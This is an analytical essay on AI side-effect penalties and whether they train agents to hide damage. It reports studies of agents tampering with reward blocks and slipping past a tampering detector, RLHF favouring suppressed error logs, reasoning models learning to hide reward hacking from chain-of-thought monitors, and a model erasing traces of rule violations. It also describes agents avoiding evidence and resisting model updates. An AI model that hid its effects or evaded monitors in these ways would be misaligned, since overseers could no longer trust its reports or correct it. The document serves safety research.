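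Kim and colleagues distinguish this kind of ignorance from the kind a standard POMDP describes. When a designer lists the variables, temperature can be included even if the agent cannot observe it, and the agent can keep a range of estimates for it. A model that learns its own variables from colour pictures may have no variable for temperature, so it cannot represent any uncertainty about it. In the wax experiment, the researchers solved this by adding the right sensor, but they already knew that temperature was the relevant variable.

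A workable measure also has to exempt effects that are too chaotic to foresee, but Krakovna pointed out that an agent might then have an incentive to cause them deliberately. For example, the agent could dispose of waste by releasing it into a storm, where the agent could not predict who would be harmed.

An impact measure probably needs information about human preferences, and Krakovna suggested that one source is the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a room contains intact vases, the people who live there must have been avoiding them, and the agent can infer that it should do the same. The people have also kept the room free of poisonous gas, but the agent can learn from that only if its representation distinguishes the gas from air.

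## Do trained systems hide what is penalised?

To test directly whether training with an impact measure leads an agent to hide its effects, researchers would need to train the agent under a side-effect penalty computed from a sensor, let it interfere with that sensor, and separately record what it actually changed. None of the impact-measure experiments described so far does all of this, and possibly nobody has run such a test. SafeLife, for instance, recorded the actual damage but gave the agent no way to hide it. The existing evidence comes from systems trained on other signals, so it bears on impact measures only indirectly.

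A system may plan to hide its effects, as the vase robot did, or training may select for hiding, as with Armstrong's trial-and-error robot. Training can even select for behaviour that exploits a sensor gap the designer is unaware of and the system does not represent.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which an agent can physically disturb the feedback it learns from. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the reward. A program with access to the true reward moves the second block to the right position, and the agent reads off the distance. The agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks. If it moves the second block, only the next reading is wrong, because the program then puts the block back.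 But the program always places the second block relative to where the first originally stood, so moving the first block makes every later reading wrong.

The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room, and standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

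Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. The one that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Another learned by imitating a demonstrator whose actions reached it through the blocks. It could in theory have fixed the blocks in place to make the demonstrator easier to imitate, but it left the blocks alone and gathered apples. The third learned from a supervisor's advice about each action's long-term value, and tried to maximise the advised value one step at a time. It also gathered apples, until its route took it next to a block, which it picked up and carried.

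Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, measured how often such agents tampered. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading in the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The ranges in the table cover two learning algorithms.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
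|---|---|---|
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards read from the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

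#### A penalty that the agent learned to get round

Uesato and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment when they penalised an agent for detected tampering. They first trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples and checked it on an agent that tampered freely. The network flagged every episode in which that agent tampered. They then trained a new agent, subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering. This penalty also reached the agent through the blocks, and an agent that kept tampering could have overwritten it, so the researchers ended the episode whenever the estimate passed 50%.

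The penalised agent still learned to tamper, though it took longer than an agent without the penalty. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Agents without the penalty carried one block to a better position, but the penalised agent alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. The detector had been nearly perfect on the behaviour it was built to recognise, but training produced a different behaviour with the same result.

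The same detector was useful when the agent had little to gain from tampering. When Uesato and colleagues added it to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2% and the agent's score hardly changed. A designer who tested the penalty only on that agent would have concluded that it worked.

The vase robot has much less to gain from hiding than this agent did. By moving a block, the agent could raise its apparent reward far above anything it could earn from apples, and the rewards in these runs were roughly 300 times their normal scale. Hiding a broken vase saves the robot only a detour. The agent was also penalised for the tampering itself, and had no separate damage to hide. The penalty did not clearly make tampering more common, either. Results for the agents that learned from rewards in the blocks varied by about 20% between training runs, so the difference between 78% and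 84% is weak evidence of an effect.

These agents learned by trial and error which actions led to high readings, and training selected the movements that the detector missed. None of them needed a plan to deceive anyone.

#### Why some agents left the blocks alone

The approval agents tampered less because each action had to improve their score immediately. They tampered when they came across an opportunity, but did not work to create one. An agent of this kind would probably not put a photograph over a camera so that it could break a vase later, but it would still hide something if hiding improved its next score.

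In the last row of the table, Uesato and colleagues also separated the action an agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy (its rule for choosing actions). It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other. Suppose that moving a block adds 50 to the next reading. An agent that gets feedback on the action it took then overvalues moving the block by 50 points. A decoupled agent that moves the block may be asking about walking towards an apple, and the extra 50 inflates that answer as much as it would inflate an answer about moving the block.

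In symbols, the reading is

d = δ(s, k) + c

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true opinion of action k in state s, and c is the distortion. Since the agent draws k independently of the action that causes c, the distortion favours no action over any other on average, and learning proceeds as if it were absent. With one of the two algorithms, this brought tampering down to the accidental rate of 6%.

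The argument requires c to be the same whatever the agent asks about, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions vary with the question. For example, a doctored camera picture might improve a supervisor's opinion of careless actions without changing their opinion of careful ones.

### Raters who see only the log

A person who judges an agent's work is also a kind of sensor, and developers train language models partly on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, a network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce runs that the network scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a model when people see only part of each run.

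Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, counting everything that happened in it. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. To the rater, the run appears to be worth

G_obs(s) = the average of G over those possible runs, weighted by the rater's belief

Let J be the average of G over the runs that a policy produces, and J_obs the average of G_obs. People want the policy with the highest J, but with enough comparisons RLHF selects the one with the highest J_obs. The two figures differ by the rater's mistakes. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them, then

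J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose no policy both looks best to raters and is best. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the reduced underestimation overjustification when it comes with a loss in real performance. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

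This is the paper's main theorem. It assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, and that the standard method treats raters as if they had seen everything.

#### Suppressing an error message

The paper's example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the driver earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can install CUDA with ordinary logging or with error messages suppressed. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. People would rather not have failures hidden from them, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

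An open failure is therefore worth 1 − 5 = −4, a hidden failure −4 − r, and stopping after the driver 1. When the log mentions only the driver, the rater believes with probability p_H that the agent hid a failure. The apparent value of that log is

p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H)(1) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choice between the two methods depends only on how failures look. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

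p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

If people add no extra penalty for hiding, r is 0 and the threshold is 1, so hiding is the better option for the agent unless the rater is certain of it. The threshold falls to 50% suspicion when r is 5, and to 10% when r is 45. A larger penalty for hiding helps, but it counts against the agent only in proportion to the rater's suspicion. Similarly, a larger penalty per broken object deterred the vase robot only when the photograph might fall off.

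With r = 5 and an 80% chance that the installation succeeds, the three sensible plans have these values:

| Plan | True value | To a rater with 20% suspicion | To a rater with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 7 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |

The trusting rater's feedback selects the plan that suppresses errors, for a true loss of 1 point, while the more suspicious rater's feedback selects the honest installation.

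But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent should then stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, because an open attempt is worth −1 on average. But to the rater with 60% suspicion, stopping looks like a hidden failure worth −5. RLHF then selects the open attempt, even though it usually fails, because the rater can see what happened. A similar problem could arise with an impact measure that relies on people who suspect hiding, since an agent that has disturbed nothing may produce the same record as one that has hidden its effects.

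In a companion example, the agent's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows no output for NumPy when it installs successfully. If raters are confident enough that no output means success, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it. If they are less confident, RLHF selects an agent that prints a long log they would rather not see, to prove that it did the work.

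Lang and colleagues tested the CUDA example with simulated raters, and the learned behaviour switched from suppressing errors to logging them at exactly the point the formula predicted. They also gave the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see. This produced the truly best behaviour in three of four settings drawn from the two examples. In the fourth, the learned behaviour still suppressed errors. Even with a perfect model of the rater, the algorithm could not learn how much people value a success with error messages suppressed compared with one logged normally, because both produce the same log.

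Raters here penalise failures they can see, and penalise hidden ones only to the extent that they suspect them. Training keeps whichever behaviour earns better ratings, so the agent ends up hiding failures even if it doesn't intend to. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires an agent to produce false beliefs systematically in pursuit of some other outcome, and a trained habit can meet it. An impact penalty based on people's reports of damage would have the same structure, with whatever those people can inspect in place of the log. However, the theorem describes policies that are already optimal, and the tests used tiny simulated tasks. They show that the ratings favour hiding failures, but not how far a large model in ordinary training would go in hiding them.

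### Penalties on written reasoning

Most of the evidence from large models involves a different kind of penalty. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This text is an observation of the model, roughly as a camera picture is an observation of a room, and developers can have another model read it for signs of misconduct.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how well monitoring a model's chain of thought worked at OpenAI. OpenAI was training models to change code so that it passed a set of tests, and the models sometimes passed without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run, two hacks spread to nearly every task. A monitor that saw the model's actions and final output caught 60% of these cases, while one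 that could also read the chain of thought caught 95%, because the model often explicitly wrote what it was about to do.

The researchers then trained a smaller model against such a monitor, and deliberately gave it a way to cheat that they could easily measure. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. This gave them an accurate record of cheating that didn't depend on the monitor, which saw only the chain of thought.

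Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and by halfway through the monitor was catching almost every case. In the other run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It produced more honest solutions than the first model and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of that cheating. In a typical case, the model wrote about which files to look at and how to fix the problem, then changed a test so that it would pass. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a short summary of the work, says that the penalty left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the models to hide their intent.

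The penalty helped, which the vase example would not have predicted. The vase robot switches entirely from care to hiding as soon as hiding scores better. The trained model did some of both, and early in training the penalty brought only benefits. Baker and colleagues could see when this changed because they could check the model's work against the original tests. A developer with only the monitor would have seen fewer alarms, with no way to tell honest work from hidden cheating.

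The model also hid only its intention, and the side effect, an edited test, remained visible in the code. Baker and colleagues note that hacks this simple could escape notice only because the monitor was not shown the model's actions. More complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in writing. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can make a warning sign stop predicting harm, but it does not show a model hiding the harm itself. This distinction matters less for penalties on learned representations or beliefs, because they also measure an internal sign of what the agent has done rather than the change itself.

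#### Pressure on reasoning at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that produced a similar pattern. The training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. During the run, talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

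If the model hacked 100 times at the start, it mentioned about 89 of those hacks and was silent about 11. A 26% rise in hacking would bring the total to 126, of which it mentioned 80 and was silent about 46. These figures are rough because Google inferred the 26% from features of the solutions. On these figures, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged progress by the 61% fall in hacking language would have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking less.

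In a comparable Google run, the training signal was computed without access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking. The evidence that it also increased hacking is weaker, because the 26% rise compares the end of one run with its beginning, and Baker and colleagues' model hacked more as training went on even without a penalty. The run was also small, and no released model came from it.

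If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward and leaving it out does not, training will favour leaving it out, whatever the model intends. The figures give no evidence that the model planned the omission. An observation-based impact measure would create the same kind of pressure to hide effects.

#### Cases where a penalty did no visible harm

Not every penalty on reasoning has had this effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought during training. Its analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would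 otherwise have caused.

The amount of pressure probably explains much of the difference. Baker and colleagues made the whole reward depend on passing the monitor and kept training long after the model had begun to evade it. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor, and has kept its policy of avoiding it. Google has a similar policy of not training directly against its monitors, so that they remain useful, according to a passage of its report that Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

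Designers can also create a weaker pressure to hide effects when they change the training in response to what a monitor catches. Baker and colleagues point out that OpenAI repaired the training tasks in which its monitor had caught a hack, but left those in which the monitor had missed one. Over many repairs, this could favour hacks that the monitor cannot detect, although Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this. Someone who corrected a robot's training every time an impact measure registered damage would run the same risk, even if the penalty was never part of the robot's reward.

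### Can models hide things on purpose?

Until recently, most models would have struggled to deliberately disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test from early 2026 that gave more than 13 models instructions for writing their chains of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they did far better when the instruction applied to their final answers. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, remarked on the mistake, and then used the word four more times. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the success rate by at most four percentage points.

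This makes training the more likely explanation for the hiding in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Training only has to strengthen reasoning that happened to escape the monitor, so the model doesn't need to be able to control its reasoning on request. The test also showed that ordinary training on tasks with checkable answers made models much worse at following such instructions, so models don't necessarily gain this skill as their reasoning improves.

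Later evidence is less reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the highest of any current model on this kind of control, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. According to Zvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. That loss of performance is a drawback of hiding, like the robot's effort in fitting the photograph, but it will deter hiding only on tasks hard enough for the model to need its written reasoning.

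Hiding also takes fewer steps for an agent that works through software than for one that has to carry blocks across a room. Kumar and colleagues observed that an agent is closer to tampering when each of its actions is larger, because a single high-level action can set off a long sequence of smaller ones. A robot exploring at random is unlikely to make a convincing fake photograph, but a language-model agent can often change or delete a record with one command.

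In 2026 a leading developer reported that a model it was testing had broken a rule and then hidden the violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, sometimes by removing traces of its own changes. These cases are closer to hiding side effects than anything in the experiments on written reasoning, because the model interfered with the record of what it had done. They suggest that a current system can hide its changes without being specifically trained to, but they do not suggest that a penalty on changes was the cause.

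## Does penalising the agent's own beliefs remove the incentive?

An agent that covers a camera still knows what it did behind the cover, and a penalty computed from its beliefs uses that knowledge. The vase robot with the photograph still believes that the vase is broken, so it receives the 3-point penalty and nets 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 points, less than the 8 it would get by taking the detour.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, made the same proposal for rewards. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that agents scored on their observations would use it. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its score from the variables in that model. Hibbard compares this to an owner caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen.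 The owner uses a mental model to judge how the dogs are, and wants to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch that the agent can observe directly takes a random position every fourth step, and the agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the position correctly. If the agent observes the switch, it predicts correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to feed itself false observations, its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

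### Tampering with the inputs to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out more generally when an agent has reason to falsify what its reward function receives. They draw the situation as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. Two routes lead from the agent's action to its reward:

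- action → state of the world → observation → reward
- action → condition of the sensor → observation → reward

The designer wants the agent to use the first route, but the second also raises the reward. The reward can give an agent a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from an action to the reward. If the diagram has no such path, the incentive is absent, but a path means only that an incentive is possible.

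The "condition of the sensor" means the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and the observation. This relationship can vary harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head. A camera with a photograph in front of its lens still works perfectly, but its image no longer depends on the vase, which Everitt and colleagues count as tampering.

The example is a small grid in which an agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it currently sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays in the same place in that view as the agent walks around. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

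Tampering handicaps such an agent, because it needs the same view to find its way. If the reward function has a separate camera, as in the vase example, the agent can falsify that camera's picture and still see where it is going.

#### Rewards from histories and from beliefs

One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which delivers the diamond. Such a function exists whenever a fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly, and Everitt and colleagues regard this version as impractical. A useful history-based reward would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it.

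Hibbard's remedy, the other one, is to give the reward function the agent's belief as input. A belief holds no more information than the history it summarises, but it is shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamond before any tampering, and it can later clear its view by adding a fifth fake. Keeping track of where the real diamond is therefore helps a model trained to predict future observations.

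Everitt and colleagues require that the reward function interpret the belief correctly, that some observations reveal whether the task is done, and that the agent have no reason to corrupt the model that produces its beliefs. Even then, their diagram has a path from the sensor through the observation and the belief to the reward. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot use this path to make itself believe something false, but it can use it to control how much it learns.

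### From rewards to penalties

Everitt and colleagues left side effects to future work, and their result does not apply unchanged to penalties. They point out that a reward function can encourage the agent to produce clear evidence by rewarding it only when the task is clearly done. A penalty that applies only when damage is clear instead encourages the agent to keep the evidence unclear. Hibbard's agent kept watching because its score depended on accurate predictions, but a penalty for damage does not reward accuracy.

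Whether the agent gains by not looking depends on how the penalty varies with its belief. The simplest case is a penalty proportional to the probability of damage. Suppose the robot that bumped into a closed cupboard believes there is a 30% chance that a vase is broken. With its microphone on, it has a 27.5% chance of detecting a crash, which raises the probability to about 87%, and a 72.5% chance of not detecting one, which lowers the probability to about 8%. The weighted average of the two probabilities is still 30%. If the penalty for a broken vase is 3 points, the expected penalty is 0.9 whether the microphone is on or off.

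This holds for any consistent Bayesian agent, meaning one that updates by the rules of probability and knows how its sensors work. If b(s) is its present probability for state s, and b_o(s) is the probability it would hold after observation o, then

Σ Pr(o) × b_o(s) = b(s)

with the sum running over all possible observations. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the intuition that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, although seeing the milk should. The rule covers only looking, so an action that breaks or mends the vase can still move the expected belief.

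A proportional penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to blind itself, and can even give it a reason to look before acting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a vase stands behind the box, in the robot's path. The robot loses 1.5 points on average if it pushes ahead without looking, and 2 if it always takes the detour. If it looks first and takes the detour only when there is a vase, it loses an average of 1. But once the damage is done and can't be repaired, looking no longer lowers the penalty, so the robot will not make any effort to check.

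### When not looking pays

Now suppose that, to avoid penalising mere suspicion, the designer deducts the 3 points only when the robot is more than 90% sure that it broke something. After a knock with a 50% chance of breakage, a robot that opens the cupboard finds out whether anything broke and loses 1.5 points on average. If it leaves the cupboard closed, it loses nothing, because its belief stays at 50%. It has not deceived anyone or touched a sensor, and its belief is correct given its evidence.

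The threshold also makes the robot less cautious before it acts. If there is a 50% chance of a vase behind the box, looking first still loses the robot an average of 1 point, because half the time it would then have to take a detour, while pushing ahead with the microphone off loses it no points.

The incentive reverses above the threshold. A robot that is 95% sure it broke the vase loses 3 points if it does nothing further, but 2.85 on average if it opens the cupboard, since it might find the vase intact. It does better still with an unreliable test that always passes an intact vase but also passes a broken one about 47% of the time. The vase passes half the time, which lowers the robot's belief to 90% and cancels the penalty, so the expected loss is only 1.5 points. An agent that can choose among tests will prefer ones that can leave its belief just low enough to avoid the penalty.

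In general, whether the agent prefers to look depends on the curve that relates the penalty to its belief. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), the average penalty after looking is at least as high as the penalty without looking, so the agent prefers not to look. If the curve is concave (bends downwards), the agent prefers to look. If it is a straight line, the agent is indifferent. The table shows the expected penalty for a robot that believes there is a 50% chance the vase is broken, where b is the probability it assigns to breakage.

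| Penalty | Without looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| 3b (straight) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3b² (convex) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3√b (concave) | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| 3 if b is above 90% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 unless b is at most 10% | 3 | 1.5 |

Research on rewards for information uses the same mathematics with the sign reversed. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, gives the example of a reward equal to the distance between the agent's belief and a uniform distribution over all states. Maximising this reward makes the agent seek certainty. Negating it makes the agent seek uncertainty, which designers of covert or privacy-preserving systems want. An impact penalty is likewise subtracted from the agent's score.

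#### Most distances between beliefs are convex

This is a problem for impact measures, because the obvious way to build one from beliefs is to measure the distance between the agent's belief and a baseline belief. The usual distances between probability distributions, such as the sum of the absolute differences in probability and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are convex when the baseline is fixed. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) lists the divergence from a target belief among the common choices for rewarding information. Used as a penalty, the same quantity discourages the agent from gathering information.

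Suppose a cat breaks the vase on 20% of days, and the robot's work doesn't affect that. The penalty is 3 times the gap between the robot's belief that the vase is broken and the 20% baseline. A robot that never looks keeps its belief at 20% and gets no penalty. If it looks, it has a 20% chance of finding the vase broken, a gap of 0.8, and an 80% chance of finding it whole, a gap of 0.2. Checking therefore brings an average penalty of 0.96, even though the robot had no effect on the vase.

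Dropping the absolute value makes the penalty linear again, but then the robot earns points for pushing the risk below 20%, perhaps by locking up the cat. A designer could instead calculate the penalty once, before the agent acts, so that nothing it later sees or avoids seeing can change the result. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes the largest gap between two sets of probabilities, so it too would discourage looking if the agent recalculated it after each observation against a fixed baseline. Calculating it only once avoids this but ignores everything the agent learns while acting. A designer could also update the baseline with the same evidence, by asking how likely it is that a vase now found broken would have broken anyway. That requires a model of what caused the breakage, not just a belief about the vase's present condition.

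#### Putting the burden of proof on the agent

A designer could choose a penalty that encourages looking. The penalty in the last row of the table does this by deducting the full 3 points unless the robot is at least 90% sure that the vase is whole. This seems to me a better default than the threshold for guilt, but it has drawbacks. The robot loses points for every object it cannot check, including ones it never went near, and it may open every cupboard in the house to confirm that nothing is broken. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar worry that an agent seeking information about people's preferences might forcefully interrogate its user.

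A proportional penalty avoids both problems. Molloy notes that a reward linear in the belief is an ordinary reward on states, averaged over the agent's uncertainty. The belief penalty that does not reward the agent for choosing ignorance is therefore equivalent to a penalty on modelled states.

### When the expected belief can be moved

The argument for a proportional penalty assumes that the agent's estimate of the damage is a consistent Bayesian belief. If the penalty uses an estimator that doesn't meet this condition, the agent may be able to shift the estimate in its favour.

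#### An estimator that ignores tampering

Suppose a separate program estimates the damage from camera images and assumes that one image in 100 is wrong. The robot is 95% sure that it broke the vase, and puts up its photograph of the undamaged room. If the program treats the photograph as an ordinary view, its estimate of breakage falls from 95% to 16% after one image and to 0.2% after a second. The penalty falls from 2.85 points to almost nothing. A correct update would leave the estimate at 95%, because the camera image would look the same whether or not the vase was broken.

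The standard POMDP can represent the correct update, since the probability of each reading can depend on the agent's last action as well as on the state. A photograph that stays in front of the lens must also be part of the state. If the model has no variable for whether something is in front of the lens, the agent will keep treating each new picture as fresh evidence.

Everitt and Hutter show how an agent that is still learning its goal could exploit such an estimator. Their agent plays chess and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. Given these beliefs, the expected value of losing is −1/3, which is worse than the 0 for a neutral result. But the agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read +1. The estimator treats that reading as accurate, which makes losing certain to be worth +1 in its estimate, so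 the agent expects a score of 1.

Their remedy permits only actions after which the agent expects the same readings that its beliefs about the goal would predict, so the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with unfalsified readings. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever nobody has tampered.

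The same weakness appears when an agent asks people which effects they mind. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observed that an agent may avoid asking a question whose answer would change its values, or phrase it to get a different answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will settle on a career by asking one parent, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child treats either answer as final, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, a robot that learned in this way whether scratches matter would ask the person in the house who minds them least.

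Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change the expected result, which is the same condition as for beliefs. They also show that this condition is not always enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, but the program has an incentive to reverse the rule because losing is easier than winning. They therefore recommend the stronger condition that what the agent learns should depend only on facts about its environment that it cannot control.

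#### A model trained on data the agent selects

An agent also influences its beliefs through the experience it learns from. Suppose that of 100 cupboards, 60 hold books and 40 hold glass, and that a knock breaks something in 30 of the glass ones. The true risk from knocking a cupboard at random is 30%. If the robot opens only cupboards that do not rattle, its records will contain 60 knocks and no damage, and a network fitted to them will predict no risk for any cupboard. The penalty for the next knock then falls from 0.9 to zero. A Bayesian agent that accounted for its own habit of avoiding rattling cupboards would not make this mistake, but ordinary training does not automatically correct for that habit.

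Everitt and colleagues identify a related limit. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some future observation might reveal that fact. In their grid, the agent could always clear its view, but a robot can leave a cupboard closed permanently, and training then doesn't encourage its model to represent what is inside.

Using only the most probable model can also discourage the agent from looking for damage. Hibbard makes this simplification because keeping a full range of models is harder to compute. Within each model, the penalty is proportional to the probability of damage, but it can change abruptly when a different model becomes the most probable. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that knocks are harmless and a 40% chance that they always break something. The penalty under the likelier model is zero. Opening the cupboard has a 40% chance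 of showing that the other model is right, which would bring a 3-point penalty, so an agent that considers both models when planning expects to lose 1.2 points by looking.

#### An agent that alters its own model

Naiff and Goel's condition that the agent must not tamper with its own world model rules out the most direct evasion, in which the robot breaks the vase and then edits its memory. Editing lowers the expected penalty if the robot predicts the penalty that its edited model will produce, but not if it scores the plan with its current model, which still represents the vase as broken.

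Everitt and colleagues recommend scoring with the current model, and distinguish two kinds of agent that do this. One kind takes into account that a changed model would make it act differently later, so it may try to preserve its current model. That protects the penalty from corruption, but the agent might also resist an update that adds a variable for scratches on the floor. The other kind plans as if its current model will always guide it. It has no reason to change the model or to stop anyone else from changing it, so its designers can correct the model. However, it will not guard the model against accidents.

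Training can also change the agent's world model without any decision by the agent. If designers train the whole network to reduce the penalty, they reward it for no longer representing damage. Similarly, the monitor's penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment taught a model to stop writing about its hacks. Training the world model only to predict, without the penalty, removes this direct pressure, although the agent still chooses much of the data the model learns from.

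The result for both kinds of agent also requires the model and its beliefs to be private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if an operator reads the robot's beliefs and switches it off when they show a broken vase. The robot then has a reason to change its beliefs, or what the operator can read of them, even if the penalty itself gives it none.

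## Which penalties over world states remove the incentive, and what do they assume?

A penalty on states, even one averaged over the agent's uncertainty, needs a formula for how much each state differs from the baseline. Some of the best-tested formulas measure which other states the agent can still reach.

### Relative reachability

Suppose an agent is in state x and tries to get to state y. Let N be the number of steps this takes, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

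R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

If γ is 0.9 and the quickest route always takes two steps, R is 0.81. If there is no route, R is 0. Without discounting, γ is 1 and R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

The simplest penalty based on this would be 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to the baseline state s′. But any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state:

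d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder y is to reach now than from the baseline. Because negative terms count as zero, the agent can't make up for losing access to one state by gaining access to another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with penalising a loss of empowerment, which measures how many states an agent can reliably reach. If the agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks, it loses access to some states and gains access to others. Its empowerment may therefore stay the same, in which case it would receive no penalty for the broken vase.

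### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) arrived at almost the same measure in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* by asking why side effects matter. They answered that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, if the agent breaks a vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow.

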